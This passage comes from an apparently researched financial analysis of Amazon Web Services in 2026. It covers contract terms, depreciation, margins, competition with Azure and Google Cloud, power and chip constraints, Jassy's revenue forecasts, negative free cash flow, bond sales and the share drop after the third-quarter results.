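Jassy replies that AWS rents out most of its new AI capacity on terms of at least five years. This is a strong reply because those terms cover the years in dispute. Suppose the market rent for the $100 of servers fell from $35 a year to $17.50 after three years. Without a contract, AWS's return over five years would drop from 22% to about 14%. With a five-year contract at a fixed price, AWS would still earn 22%, and the customer would overpay for old chips.

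Fixed prices can also work against AWS. Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked on the call whether long contracts protect AWS's returns when its own costs rise. Jassy said that the agreed prices hold for the whole term, and that AWS factors higher costs into new contracts. But AWS signs some contracts years before it delivers the capacity, and buys the servers only a few months before. If memory prices jump in between, AWS seems to bear the increase. If the price of a server rose from $100 to $110, its return over five years would fall from 22% a year to about 18%. That is still a good investment, so higher memory prices threaten AWS much less than short server lives do.

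Contracts also shift Amazon's risk from its chips to its customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic remain able to pay, the problem Burry describes does little harm to Amazon's returns before the sixth year. It matters far more if a lab fails, because AWS would have to find a new customer for servers already several years old.

### AWS's profit margin and the depreciation still to come

So far the spending surge has not hurt AWS's profitability. Its operating margin was 35% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to CRN, and 39.4% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 32.9% a year earlier, as Gerut reported. Part of that rise came from contracts Amazon has signed to secure electricity. Accounting rules treat some of these contracts as financial derivatives, so Amazon records any change in their value each quarter as a gain or loss, even though no cash changes hands. The gain that quarter was about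 $600 million, most of it in AWS. Without it, AWS's margin would have been about 38%.

AWS earned $17.8 billion on revenue of $46.0 billion in the third quarter, according to Amazon. That is a margin of about 39%, up from less than 35% a year earlier.

Many investors had expected AI to lower the margin, as the J.P. Morgan analyst Doug Anmuth pointed out on the July call. Olsavsky, Amazon's finance chief, attributed the increase to tight control of fixed costs, fuller use of servers and Amazon's cheaper chips, and warned that margins would fluctuate. Jassy added that AI's margins were slightly ahead of where core services had been "at the same point of evolution". That comparison offers limited reassurance, because core services were then a young business and Amazon has not said what they earned.

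AWS's total margin is a poor guide to AI's margin, because AI was only about 15% of revenue in the second quarter. If AI earned a 10% margin, core services would need to earn about 43% for AWS as a whole to reach 38%. If AI then grew to half of revenue and neither margin changed, AWS's margin would fall to about 26%. At $1 trillion in revenue, the difference between 38% and 26% would be $120 billion a year, more than twice what AWS earned in 2025. Jassy expects AI's margin to rise as the business matures, and Trainium should help. But according to Fintool, Garman said in February that AWS would probably pass the savings from Trainium on to customers. That would help AWS win business but do little for its margin.

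Depreciation is the other reason to expect lower margins. Amazon's management warned in October 2025 that depreciation from AI spending would make AWS's margin fluctuate, according to VectorShift's summary of that quarter's earnings call. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon's total depreciation and amortization rose 31% from a year earlier, to $20.0 billion, while its purchases of property and equipment rose 68%, to $54.2 billion. Companies start to depreciate an asset only when it is ready to use, so the money Amazon has put into unfinished data centers has yet to affect its profits. AWS's property and equipment grew from $190 billion to $223 billion in the first quarter, about three times as fast as its revenue.

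Higher depreciation does not have to reduce the margin. Another $100 billion of servers with five-year lives would add $20 billion of depreciation a year. If they brought in $35 billion of cash a year, as in the first example, AWS's operating income would rise by $15 billion before the cost of buildings. If they brought in half as much, because customers were slow to arrive or prices had dropped, depreciation would be the same and operating income would fall by $2.5 billion.

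A shorter estimate of server lives would have a larger effect. If the same $100 billion of servers were depreciated over three years instead of five, they would cost $33 billion a year, $13 billion more. At July's run rate, that would cut AWS's margin by about eight percentage points. The change could also come suddenly, because a company that revises an estimate spreads the remaining cost over the remaining years without restating past profits. If Amazon had expected a $100 server to last six years and decided after three that it would last only four, it would charge the remaining $50 in the fourth year, three times the previous year's charge.

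## 2026: competing clouds and the limits of power, chips and memory

AWS grew 39% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest growth in more than four years, but lost market share. A smaller share of a much larger market could still be worth $600 billion a year, but Jassy's forecast depends on how large the market becomes, how much of it AWS keeps and whether it can get enough data centers built.

### Growth at the three large clouds

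For years Microsoft published Azure's growth rate each quarter but not its revenue. In October 2026 it disclosed the revenue for the first time, $33.2 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). The table compares Azure with AWS and Google Cloud. The second-quarter growth rates come from Tunguz, and the third-quarter figures come from the companies' results as compiled in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026).

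| | Growth, Q4 2025 | Growth, Q2 2026 | Growth, Q3 2026 | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Increase on Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 24% | 37% | 39% | $46.0 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Azure | 39% | 43% | 48% | $33.2 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Google Cloud | 48% | 82% | 103% | $30.7 billion | $15.5 billion |

Jassy usually responds to such comparisons by saying that a smaller business can grow by a higher percentage while adding less revenue. That is still true of Azure, which added less revenue than AWS, but no longer of Google Cloud, which was less than half the size of AWS a year earlier and added $2.5 billion more than AWS did. Between the second and third quarters alone, Google Cloud's revenue rose by $5.9 billion and AWS's by $3.8 billion. If both kept adding those amounts every quarter, Google Cloud would overtake AWS in about two years.

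However, Google's total includes sales of whole systems built with TPUs, the AI accelerators it designs, which it now installs in customers' data centers. AWS doesn't yet make this kind of sale. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth. Selling systems lifts revenue faster than renting them out. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, described growth without the systems as "very, very strong". If TPU system sales brought in more than about $2.5 billion in the quarter, AWS still added more ordinary cloud revenue than Google did. Google Cloud's total also includes subscriptions to Google's office software, for which AWS has no large equivalent.

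Microsoft's figures are harder to compare. Besides Azure's revenue, Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* gives $63.9 billion for "Microsoft Cloud", which adds products such as Microsoft 365, and $76.8 billion for a new, even broader segment called "Agents and Infra". Microsoft publishes operating income only for the segment, so Azure's own operating income isn't public. Google Cloud's operating margin rose from about 24% to 36.2% in a year, not far below AWS's 39%. There is little sign that Google is growing by selling computing at a loss.

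Alphabet's capital expenditure more than doubled to $51.4 billion in the third quarter, and the company expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). While computing capacity is scarce, the cloud that opens a data center first is likely to win the customer, so Alphabet's plans directly threaten AWS's market share. Alphabet may not be able to sustain this spending for long. It sold $84.8 billion of shares in June to help pay for the buildout, its free cash flow in the third quarter was negative $9.1 billion, and its shares fell more than 11% after the results.

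### The market that $600 billion requires

Synergy Research Group estimates how much companies spend on cloud infrastructure each quarter. The estimates include rented computing, platforms developers build on, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. The table combines figures from ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market*, Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* and Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

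| Third quarter | Market | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $45 billion | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 2025 | $107 billion | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| 2026 | $168 billion | 26% | 19% | 16% |

AWS's market share fell by four percentage points over four years, then by another three in a single year. Part of the latest drop may come from a change in which companies Synergy counts. SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter, with a combined 5% of the market. The three largest clouds held 67% in the second quarter (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*) and 61% in the third, a very large change for three months. Without the two newcomers, AWS's share would have been about 27%.

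Even so, most of the decline in AWS's market share is real, because the market grew 55% in a year while AWS grew 39%. If that gap in growth persisted, AWS's share would fall below 20% within three years.

At the third quarter's pace, the market is worth $672 billion a year. The next table shows how large the market must be for AWS to reach a $600 billion run rate in early 2036, ten years after Jassy's remark. The last row uses roughly the share AWS would have if it lost one point every year.

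| AWS's share | Market needed | Multiple of the present market | Market growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | $2.3 trillion | 3.4 | 14% |
| 20% | $3.0 trillion | 4.5 | 17% |
| 16% | $3.75 trillion | 5.6 | 20% |

These figures are slightly too high. AWS reported revenue of $46.0 billion, but 26% of $168 billion is $43.7 billion, so Synergy seems to leave out some of what AWS sells. Correcting for that would lower each market estimate by about 5%.

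Published forecasts are compatible with all three rows over the years they cover. In its October update, Gartner forecast that spending on rented infrastructure would grow 26% in 2027, and IDC expected the whole public cloud, including subscription software, to grow 21% in 2026. Both companies define the market differently from Synergy, so only the growth rates are worth comparing. If the market as Synergy defines it grew 26% over the next year, growth could then slow to an average of about 12% a year and AWS could still reach $600 billion at its present share. If its share fell to 20%, the market would need to grow about 16% a year.

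Losing share therefore makes the forecast harder to meet but doesn't rule it out. If AWS's share fell from 26% to 20%, the market would have to grow about three percentage points faster each year for nearly a decade. The fall would be a bigger problem for Jassy's $1 trillion figure, because AWS would then need a market of $5 trillion a year. That is close to what the world spent on information technology in 2025, including phone service, according to Gartner.

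### Specialist providers and the labs' own data centers

AI labs can also rent from neoclouds, specialist providers that mostly offer AI accelerators and few of the databases and other services that AWS sells alongside them. CoreWeave, one of the best known, had almost no cloud revenue in 2023 but earned well over $1 billion a quarter by late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*. A year later, CoreWeave held about 2% of the market, or roughly $3 billion a quarter.

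A lab with enough money can build its own data centers instead. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that its Stargate project, whose partners include SoftBank and Oracle, would invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. xAI also built its own, and SpaceX bought the lab in 2026. The combined company has 3% of the market Synergy measures, which makes it the sixth-largest provider. AWS can lose such a lab as a customer and then have to compete with it. Anthropic has 2%, presumably because Synergy counts what developers pay it directly to use its models. It is less of a threat to AWS because it spends part of that money there.

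Anthropic's contracts give some idea of how much computing business AWS might miss out on. The lab's commitments total $895.4 billion, including minimum payments of about $276 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That leaves up to $619 billion, or 69%, for other suppliers. Amazon's minimum is 12% of the total. Anthropic may well spend more than the minimum with all three clouds, but it plainly doesn't intend to depend on them.

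An AI lab that built its own data centers would keep the profit it now pays to a cloud provider. AWS keeps about 39% of its revenue as operating income, though its margin on AI services is probably lower. But the lab would have to raise the capital years in advance, find the power, and bear the loss if its chips lost value faster than expected.

John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to find profitability "a huge challenge" and some to merge. That would help AWS only up to a point, because someone could buy a bankrupt neocloud's data centers cheaply and rent them out for less than AWS charges.

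Large clouds also rent capacity from neoclouds when they can't build fast enough. On the October call, Jassy said this was "about 3,500 basis points worse in operating margin" than leasing data centers long term, according to Millward. That is 35 percentage points. On $100 of revenue, a cloud company with AWS's margin would earn $39 from its own or long-leased capacity and $4 from a neocloud's. If a fifth of its revenue came from neocloud capacity, its overall margin would drop by seven points.

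Jassy is surely right about the direction, because a neocloud has to cover its own borrowing costs and profit before the larger company renting from it earns anything. The size is his own estimate, which he used to compare AWS favorably with its rivals, and it is hard to check because Microsoft doesn't publish Azure's margin. The comparison also leaves out the advantages of renting. A short rental brings in revenue at once and ends with the contract, whereas Amazon will own its buildings for 30 years whether or not there is demand for them. The claim also doesn't apply to a lab that rents directly from a neocloud, since only one company then adds its profit to the price.

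### Whether AWS needs a leading model of its own

AWS sells other companies' models, and some of those companies could become less willing to share the revenue with it. On the July call, Doug Anmuth of J.P. Morgan asked whether Amazon needs its own leading model. Jassy answered that AWS "can have a wildly successful business without its own frontier model", according to VectorShift's transcript.

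He relied on his argument for Bedrock, that no model will stay ahead for long, and added that customers are becoming more interested in open models. As a precedent, he said in October that people had expected TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI systems, to dominate, but that PyTorch is now much bigger.

Amazon is developing a frontier model anyway. Jassy said it would give the company more control over cost, development speed and which abilities get priority in training. He expects it to be about as good as the other leading models within a few years.

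Google is the main reason to doubt that AWS can manage without a leading AI model of its own. Google designs chips, trains the Gemini models and sells both through its own cloud. "Nobody else has that," said Ben Kessler, who runs 66degrees, which sells Google Cloud services and so has an interest in the claim. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said customers who build agents with Gemini go on to buy computing, storage and databases from Google. Jassy says the same happens at AWS. Google keeps all the revenue from Gemini, while AWS has to give Anthropic part of what customers pay for Claude. If only two or three labs keep producing leading models, they can demand a larger share.

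Google's growth doesn't prove that the model is responsible, though, since TPU systems also contributed. Azure is the better test. As Tunguz points out, Microsoft doesn't own a frontier model either, and Azure is growing faster than AWS. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and worked closely with it for years, but Amazon has now invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. AWS can probably reach a very large revenue without its own model, but its profit is less secure because it depends on Jassy being right that several models will be about equally good.

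### How many gigawatts $600 billion would take

AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its 2025 total by the end of 2027, a goal Jassy said in July was on track. Amazon's letter and the July call don't give the total, but Jassy's comments in October 2025 limit what it could be. He said then that capacity had doubled since 2022 and that AWS had added more than 3.8 gigawatts in the previous 12 months, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*.

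If capacity had doubled, AWS had built half of it in about three years. If it built all of that half, 3.8 gigawatts, in the final year, the total would have been 7.6 gigawatts. If it added 3.8 gigawatts in each of the three years, the total would have been about 23 gigawatts. Construction had probably been speeding up, so the true figure should lie between the two.

AWS's run rate was $132 billion at the time, which works out to between $5.8 billion and $17 billion of revenue a year per gigawatt. At those rates, $600 billion would take between 35 and 104 gigawatts. At the rough figure for OpenAI's enlarged contract, $6.25 billion a year per gigawatt, it would take 96. The weakest part of the estimate is its assumption that each gigawatt will keep earning what it earned in 2025.

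AWS would have to add roughly 3 to 8 gigawatts a year until early 2036. That pace is demanding but not impossible, since AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025. Whichever total is right, AWS would have to build faster to double its capacity by the end of 2027 than it would on average to meet the forecast. If revenue per gigawatt held steady, the doubled capacity would support a run rate of about $264 billion, and AWS would then need to multiply its capacity by a little under 2.3 over the next eight years to reach $600 billion.

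The comparison with electricity use is more worrying. At full load, one gigawatt of capacity uses 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, so 35 to 104 gigawatts would use about 300 to 900 terawatt-hours. Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) that the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 in 2030. Data centers rarely run at full load, but the upper end of the range is hard to reconcile with those totals unless the world's electricity supply keeps growing quickly well into the 2030s.

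Better chips could reduce the number of gigawatts AWS needs to reach $600 billion a year. If a new chip does twice as much work for the same electricity, AWS can sell twice as much computing from the same building. Its revenue per gigawatt rises as long as the price per unit of computing falls by less than half.

### What delays revenue and what raises its cost

AWS still has more demand than capacity, so for now construction limits its revenue more than demand does. The main obstacle is getting electricity to the sites. The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook lists grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory as limits on growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support,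 and the agency expects companies will not build all of them. AWS's oldest and largest group of data centers is in Northern Virginia.

A late connection postpones revenue and raises costs a little. Amazon can delay most of its spending on servers, but it will already have paid for the land and much of the building. On the estimate above, each gigawatt that opens a year late costs AWS between $5.8 billion and $17 billion in sales.

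Local opposition has the same effect. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The 41 measures cover a tiny part of the country, and a company that loses a vote can look for another town. But it needs a town where the grid has power to spare, and residents there can now see that opponents usually win.

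Chips are scarce as well. Amazon said that by April 2026 Trainium2 had largely sold out, Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed, and customers had reserved a significant part of Trainium4 about 18 months before AWS expected to offer it widely. In October Jassy said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That comes to 2.25 million a year, only slightly more than the 2.1 million AI chips AWS had received in the year to April. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that much of AWS's growth in AI has to come from more powerful chips, not just more of them. Amazon designs its own chips but, like Nvidia and Google, relies on outside factories for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a single unit, which is also in short supply.

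Memory has mostly raised the cost of growth. Jassy blamed memory and other components when Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, according to Millward. If prices explain the whole increase, Amazon is paying 10% more for the same capacity. Spread over five years, the extra $20 billion adds $4 billion a year to depreciation, which lowers AWS's margin by about two percentage points at its third-quarter run rate. Microsoft also cited higher memory and storage costs in its $45.2 billion of quarterly capital spending, according to Yicai, so the increase probably hasn't put AWS at a disadvantage to its main rivals.

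AI companies can usually get memory by outbidding other buyers. The research company IDC says that supply agreements and existing AI orders take up about half of the available capacity, and it expects phone and PC makers to ship about 14% fewer devices in 2026 (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). Expensive memory may help AWS reach $600 billion, because AWS factors higher costs into the price of new contracts. Its revenue would then rise without AWS selling more computing, and its profit margin would fall.

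Over ten years, higher component prices threaten Amazon's return on investment more than its revenue. Delays could reduce revenue, because customers who can't get capacity from AWS may sign with Google or Microsoft instead. If those contracts run for five years, as most of AWS's own AI contracts do, AWS will have to wait until the 2030s for another chance to win the customers. Without such losses, a one-year delay to the whole plan would only move the $600 billion from 2036 to 2037.

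## October to December 2026: forecasts of 40% growth and negative free cash flow

On October 29, 2026, Amazon reported third-quarter AWS revenue of $46.0 billion, up 39.3% from a year earlier. Jassy said growth had sped up for the sixth quarter in a row, even though AWS had already been adding a lot of capacity a year before. He also said that core computing and storage were both growing at their fastest rates in years.

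| Quarter | AWS revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Increase on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $35.6 billion | 24% | $2.6 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $37.6 billion | 28% | $2.0 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $42.2 billion | 37% | $4.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39.3% | $3.8 billion |

As the last column shows, AWS added less revenue in the third quarter than in the second, although its yearly growth rate rose. Dolphin Research (2026) reports in *亚马逊三季度财报* that management's only explanation was that new capacity opens unevenly from quarter to quarter. That is plausible for a business that sells capacity almost as fast as it installs it, and one quarter proves little. But Jassy's new projections require these quarterly increases to get much larger.

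### Growth above 40% in 2027 and 2028

Jassy projected that AWS would grow by more than 40% in 2027 and again in 2028. MarketWatch's *Amazon's stock drops* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Favuzza, of the investment bank Jefferies' trading desk, wrote that multi-year outlooks are practically unheard of among the large cloud companies. The projection for 2027 matched what large banks already expected, but they had expected about 35% for 2028, Dolphin Research reports.

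Jassy also gave a timeframe for the $1 trillion forecast he had made in July. In Amazon's press release, he wrote that no business has ever had $1 trillion in revenue and "we may have two of them in the next 5-10 years". He sounded surer about AWS on the earnings call. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Jassy believes AWS will become a business of $1 trillion or more in that time.

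AWS can come close to 40% growth in 2027 without improving on its recent pace. Its revenue would grow by about 35% that year if it kept adding $3.8 billion to its quarterly revenue every quarter, and by 41% if it added $4.6 billion, as it did in the second quarter of 2026. The same increases would produce growth of only about 25% and 30% in 2028, because the base would be much larger. To grow 40% in both years, AWS would have to add about $5 billion a quarter during 2027 and $7 billion a quarter during 2028.

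Amazon plans to double AWS's power capacity by the end of 2027, which would support a run rate of about $264 billion. Growth of 40% would put the run rate at $279 billion by then, only 6% more. Another 40% in 2028 would require adding roughly 6 to 18 gigawatts that year if revenue per gigawatt held steady, compared with the 3.9 that AWS added in 2025. Newer chips may earn more per gigawatt, but 40% growth would still be harder to reach in 2028 than in 2027.

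Sales of Trainium chips to other companies, due to begin in late 2027, could raise growth. Favuzza thought growth might exceed 40% if Amazon counted them. Each $2.5 billion of chip sales would add about one percentage point to growth in 2028. Amazon hasn't said whether its projection includes these sales.

### What faster growth does to the $600 billion forecast

AWS's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 was $125.8 billion. If it also grows 40% in the fourth quarter, its revenue for the year will be about $176 billion. Two more years of 40% growth would bring that to $246 billion in 2027 and $344 billion in 2028. AWS would pass the old $300 billion expectation in 2028, seven or eight years earlier than Jassy's remarks in March implied.

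The table shows how fast AWS would have to grow after 2028 to reach each of Jassy's targets, depending on its growth in 2027 and 2028.

| Growth in 2027 and 2028 | Revenue in 2028 | For $600 billion in 2036 | For $1 trillion in 2036 | For $1 trillion in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | $344 billion | 7% a year | 14% a year | 43% a year |
| 30% a year | $297 billion | 9% a year | 16% a year | 50% a year |
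| 20% a year | $253 billion | 11% a year | 19% a year | 58% a year |

In March, AWS needed to grow 15% a year from its 2025 sales to reach $600 billion in 2036. If it meets the new projection, it will need only 7% a year from 2028, less than the old $300 billion expectation required. Even if growth halves to 20% in both years, AWS will then need 11% a year. The $600 billion forecast has therefore become much easier to believe since March, even if Jassy's 40% projection proves too high.

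Reaching the forecast $1 trillion in ten years would be ambitious but in keeping with AWS's past growth. To get there in five years, Jassy's early date, AWS would have to grow about 40% a year from the third quarter's $184 billion run rate. That would extend his projection for 2027 and 2028 by another three years, and he has published nothing to support that extension.

If growth instead fell by five percentage points a year after 2028, to 35% in 2029, 30% in 2030 and so on, AWS would reach $600 billion in 2030 and $1 trillion in 2033. It would stop growing in 2036, at about $1.2 trillion. A few years of very fast growth would make almost any later target easier to reach, so most of the uncertainty about 2036 is now about whether AWS can keep up its present pace until 2028.

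### How a two-year projection differs from a ten-year forecast

On the October call, Jassy said that Amazon had planned its capital expenditure for the next eight to ten quarters, according to Millward. The plan runs to late 2028 or early 2029, about as far as the growth projection. Jassy also said he could see large deals, for gigawatts or hundreds of megawatts of capacity, into 2029. Just before the results, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon earnings preview* that customers had booked AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027.

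The main risk for 2027 is that data centers open late. Chips might also arrive late, or a large customer might fail to pay. All three risks are serious, but Amazon can monitor them closely and has some control over construction.

Contracts cover much less of 2028. The backlog's average of about $95 billion a year is 28% of the $344 billion that AWS would need in 2028. AWS is already earning some of that $95 billion, and even if all of it were new, it would supply only 56% of the growth between 2026 and 2028. The share for 2028 is probably higher, because the labs will be using more of their capacity by then. But a large part of the projection depends on customers who pay as they go or haven't signed yet.

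A forecast for 2036 has almost none of this support. Amazon hasn't planned most of the data centers it would need by then, and nobody knows what computing will cost or which AI labs will still exist. Jassy's knowledge of his order book gives him an advantage over outsiders in forecasting 2028, but a much smaller one in forecasting 2036.

There is little evidence on how well Amazon's executives forecast. Their short-range record on spending is good. In October 2025, with only two months of the year left, CRN reported that Amazon expected capital expenditure of about $125 billion that year, and Amazon spent $128 billion. The forecast for 2026 had a longer range, and Amazon raised it by 10% within six months.

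Jassy's long-range forecasts have missed in both directions. His $300 billion expectation now looks far too low, while he has pushed back the date by which he expects most IT spending to move to the cloud, from between 2033 and 2038 in his 2023 estimate to between 2036 and 2046. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that he underestimated AI and overestimated how quickly companies would give up their own data centers. The $1 trillion forecast depends on both AI growth and companies leaving their own data centers.

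Mark Mahaney, an outside analyst, did no better over a much shorter period. His March forecast of AWS's 2026 revenue was about 7% below the total that now looks likely. By September, Amazon's free cash flow was already far below the negative $10 billion a year he had expected by 2027.

### Free cash flow and the cost of growth

| Period | Amazon's free cash flow |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $38.2 billion |
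| 2025 | $11.2 billion |
| 12 months to September 2026 | −$42.4 billion |

Amazon's cash from operations rose 29% to a record $168.3 billion in the 12 months to September. But spending on property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, rose by $94.8 billion to about $211 billion, or $1.25 for every dollar of cash from operations. Free cash flow was negative $33.5 billion in the third quarter alone, about four-fifths of the 12-month total, according to Dolphin Research.

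*Despite cloud boom, Amazon's stock falls on disappointing earnings and revenue miss* (Wheatley, 2026) put third-quarter capital expenditure at $77.3 billion, against the $58.7 billion analysts had expected, but Amazon kept its forecast of about $220 billion for 2026. Its cash figures imply that it had spent about $172 billion by the end of September, which leaves $48 billion for the fourth quarter. To meet the forecast, Amazon would have to reduce quarterly spending by more than a third while AWS is trying to build faster. Amazon may have paid some bills early, but it could easily exceed the forecast.

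Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more in 2027" but gave no figure. If spending rose by a quarter, to $275 billion, and cash from operations grew by another 29%, to $217 billion, free cash flow would be about negative $58 billion. As Jassy has argued since April, companies can have negative free cash flow while making good investments, but they have to borrow to cover the shortfall.

Free cash flow also leaves out Amazon's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, which could take up to $50 billion more. Amazon therefore needs considerably more cash than the $42.4 billion.

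### Borrowing and credit ratings

Amazon has sold bonds to cover the difference. The table lists four sales made in the second half of the year or just before it.

| 2026 | Bond sale | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| June | Canadian dollars, C$14 billion | $10 billion |
| July | Eight-part sale | At least $25 billion |
| September | Sterling, £4.25 billion | $5.8 billion |
| December | Convertible bonds | $13 billion |

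Together these sales raised at least $54 billion. The June sale was the largest ever in Canadian dollars (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale*). The July sale was Amazon's biggest of the year up to then (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*), and the September sale was its first in sterling (Sunil, 2026, *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale*). Borrowing in several currencies helps a company raise this much money because it can reach more lenders.

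The December bonds are convertible, which means investors can exchange them for shares at a set price and so accept a lower interest rate. Amazon will pay 0.75% a year until the bonds mature in January 2030, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. The conversion price is about $341, 30% above the share price on December 1. If every holder converted, Amazon would issue about 38 million shares, less than 0.4% of the total.

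The deal costs Amazon more than its low interest rate suggests. Amazon planned to spend $1.39 billion of the proceeds on contracts that limit how much a conversion would dilute existing shareholders. If the shares stay below the conversion price, those contracts will probably expire worthless, and Amazon will have paid more than 4% a year for the money it could use, which it can still afford. Dow Jones' *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026) lists capital expenditure, debt repayment and acquisitions as possible uses of the proceeds.

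Credit rating agencies were uneasy about the industry's spending but not alarmed about Amazon. In August, S&P expected Amazon's free cash flow to stay under pressure for two years but judged its financial flexibility still adequate, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. S&P thought Alphabet and Microsoft had much more room before facing a downgrade.

In a later report, S&P named Amazon as a company at risk of losing its AA rating, the third-highest on its scale. 鲍 writes in *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报* that the pressure could come around 2027 if profits don't rise or spending doesn't slow, a date based on a reading of S&P's charts rather than a prediction by the agency. S&P also complained that none of the six largest cloud companies had quantified its returns on AI, so Jassy's unexplained break-even estimate evidently didn't satisfy it.

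A downgrade would do Amazon little direct harm. An extra half a percentage point of interest on $54 billion of debt would cost $270 million a year, which is less than AWS earns in operating income in two days. The larger danger is that lenders grow wary of the whole industry at once. On November 30, the rating agency Moody's said it expected Amazon, four other large cloud companies and the smaller CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, with more of it borrowed, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元* (2026). Moody's warned that this raises the risk for banks, private credit funds and other investors. If they pulled back, Amazon could probably still borrow, but some of its customers might not be able to.

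### Why the shares fell on October 29

Amazon reported AWS's fastest growth in nearly five years, and its shares fell about 7% later that day. Growth beat analysts' average forecast of 38%, but Brent Thill, another Jefferies analyst, said large investors had wanted more than 40%, and Dolphin Research put their hopes at about 43%. The investors had also wanted an AWS operating margin of 40%, and Amazon reported 39%.

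The rest of the company disappointed too, and Thill called the results "mostly weak". Total sales of $201.9 billion missed forecasts by about 0.2%. Earnings of $1.89 a share missed by about 4%, although operating income of $28.1 billion was well above the $26.2 billion analysts expected. The earnings shortfall must therefore have come from outside Amazon's operations, for example from investment gains or taxes, so it is weak evidence of how its stores performed.

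Advertising was a bigger disappointment. It grew 11%, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), or 12% in other reports, against a forecast of 18%. Amazon said that moving its annual Prime Day sale from the third quarter to the second in most large countries had reduced advertising growth by about 8.5 percentage points. That explains most of the slowdown but not why analysts were surprised, since they had known about the move for months.

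The disappointment over retail also came partly from a worry about AI. Some investors fear that shoppers will soon send AI agents to buy things for them, and that agents won't look at advertisements. Jassy replied that few customers shop this way yet. Emily Collins of the research firm Forrester called the eventual effect "an open question for all of Big Tech".

Amazon also forecast fourth-quarter operating income of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion, below what analysts had predicted, according to Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*. Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, attributes some of the pressure on operating income to Amazon's satellite internet project, which is separate from AWS and the stores.

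Amazon's shares were already down more than 6% before the earnings call began, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). Jassy said on the call that spending would rise meaningfully in 2027, so that news can't have caused most of the drop. Investors sold even though the 40% growth projection was already in the press release.

That leaves the third quarter's spending and cash flow as one possible cause, and advertising and the profit forecast as the other. Spending was probably the larger cause. Capital expenditure was $18.6 billion above expectations for the quarter, while by Dolphin Research's figures, advertising fell short by a little over $1 billion. Wheatley also thought investors were mainly concerned about cash. But advertising is very profitable, and a lasting slowdown would leave Amazon with less money to pay for its data centers, so investors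 had good reason to worry about both.

Other companies' results that week fit this explanation but don't prove it. Alphabet's shares fell sharply after it reported heavy spending and weak advertising. Microsoft cut its spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion and its shares rose, but it had also beaten expectations for sales and profit.

Favuzza called AWS's projected growth "a bright spot" in an otherwise light forecast. This doesn't really contradict Thill, who was judging the quarter, while Favuzza was judging the next two years. Dolphin Research valued the shares at $312 on moderate assumptions, well above the roughly $224 they traded at after the results, but it expected worries about spending to hold the shares back for a while.

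The shares soon recovered. The terms of the convertible bonds imply a closing price of about $262 on December 1, 17% above that low and higher than before the results. Amazon had not cut its spending plans. The recovery let it set a higher conversion price and so give up fewer shares for the same $13 billion.
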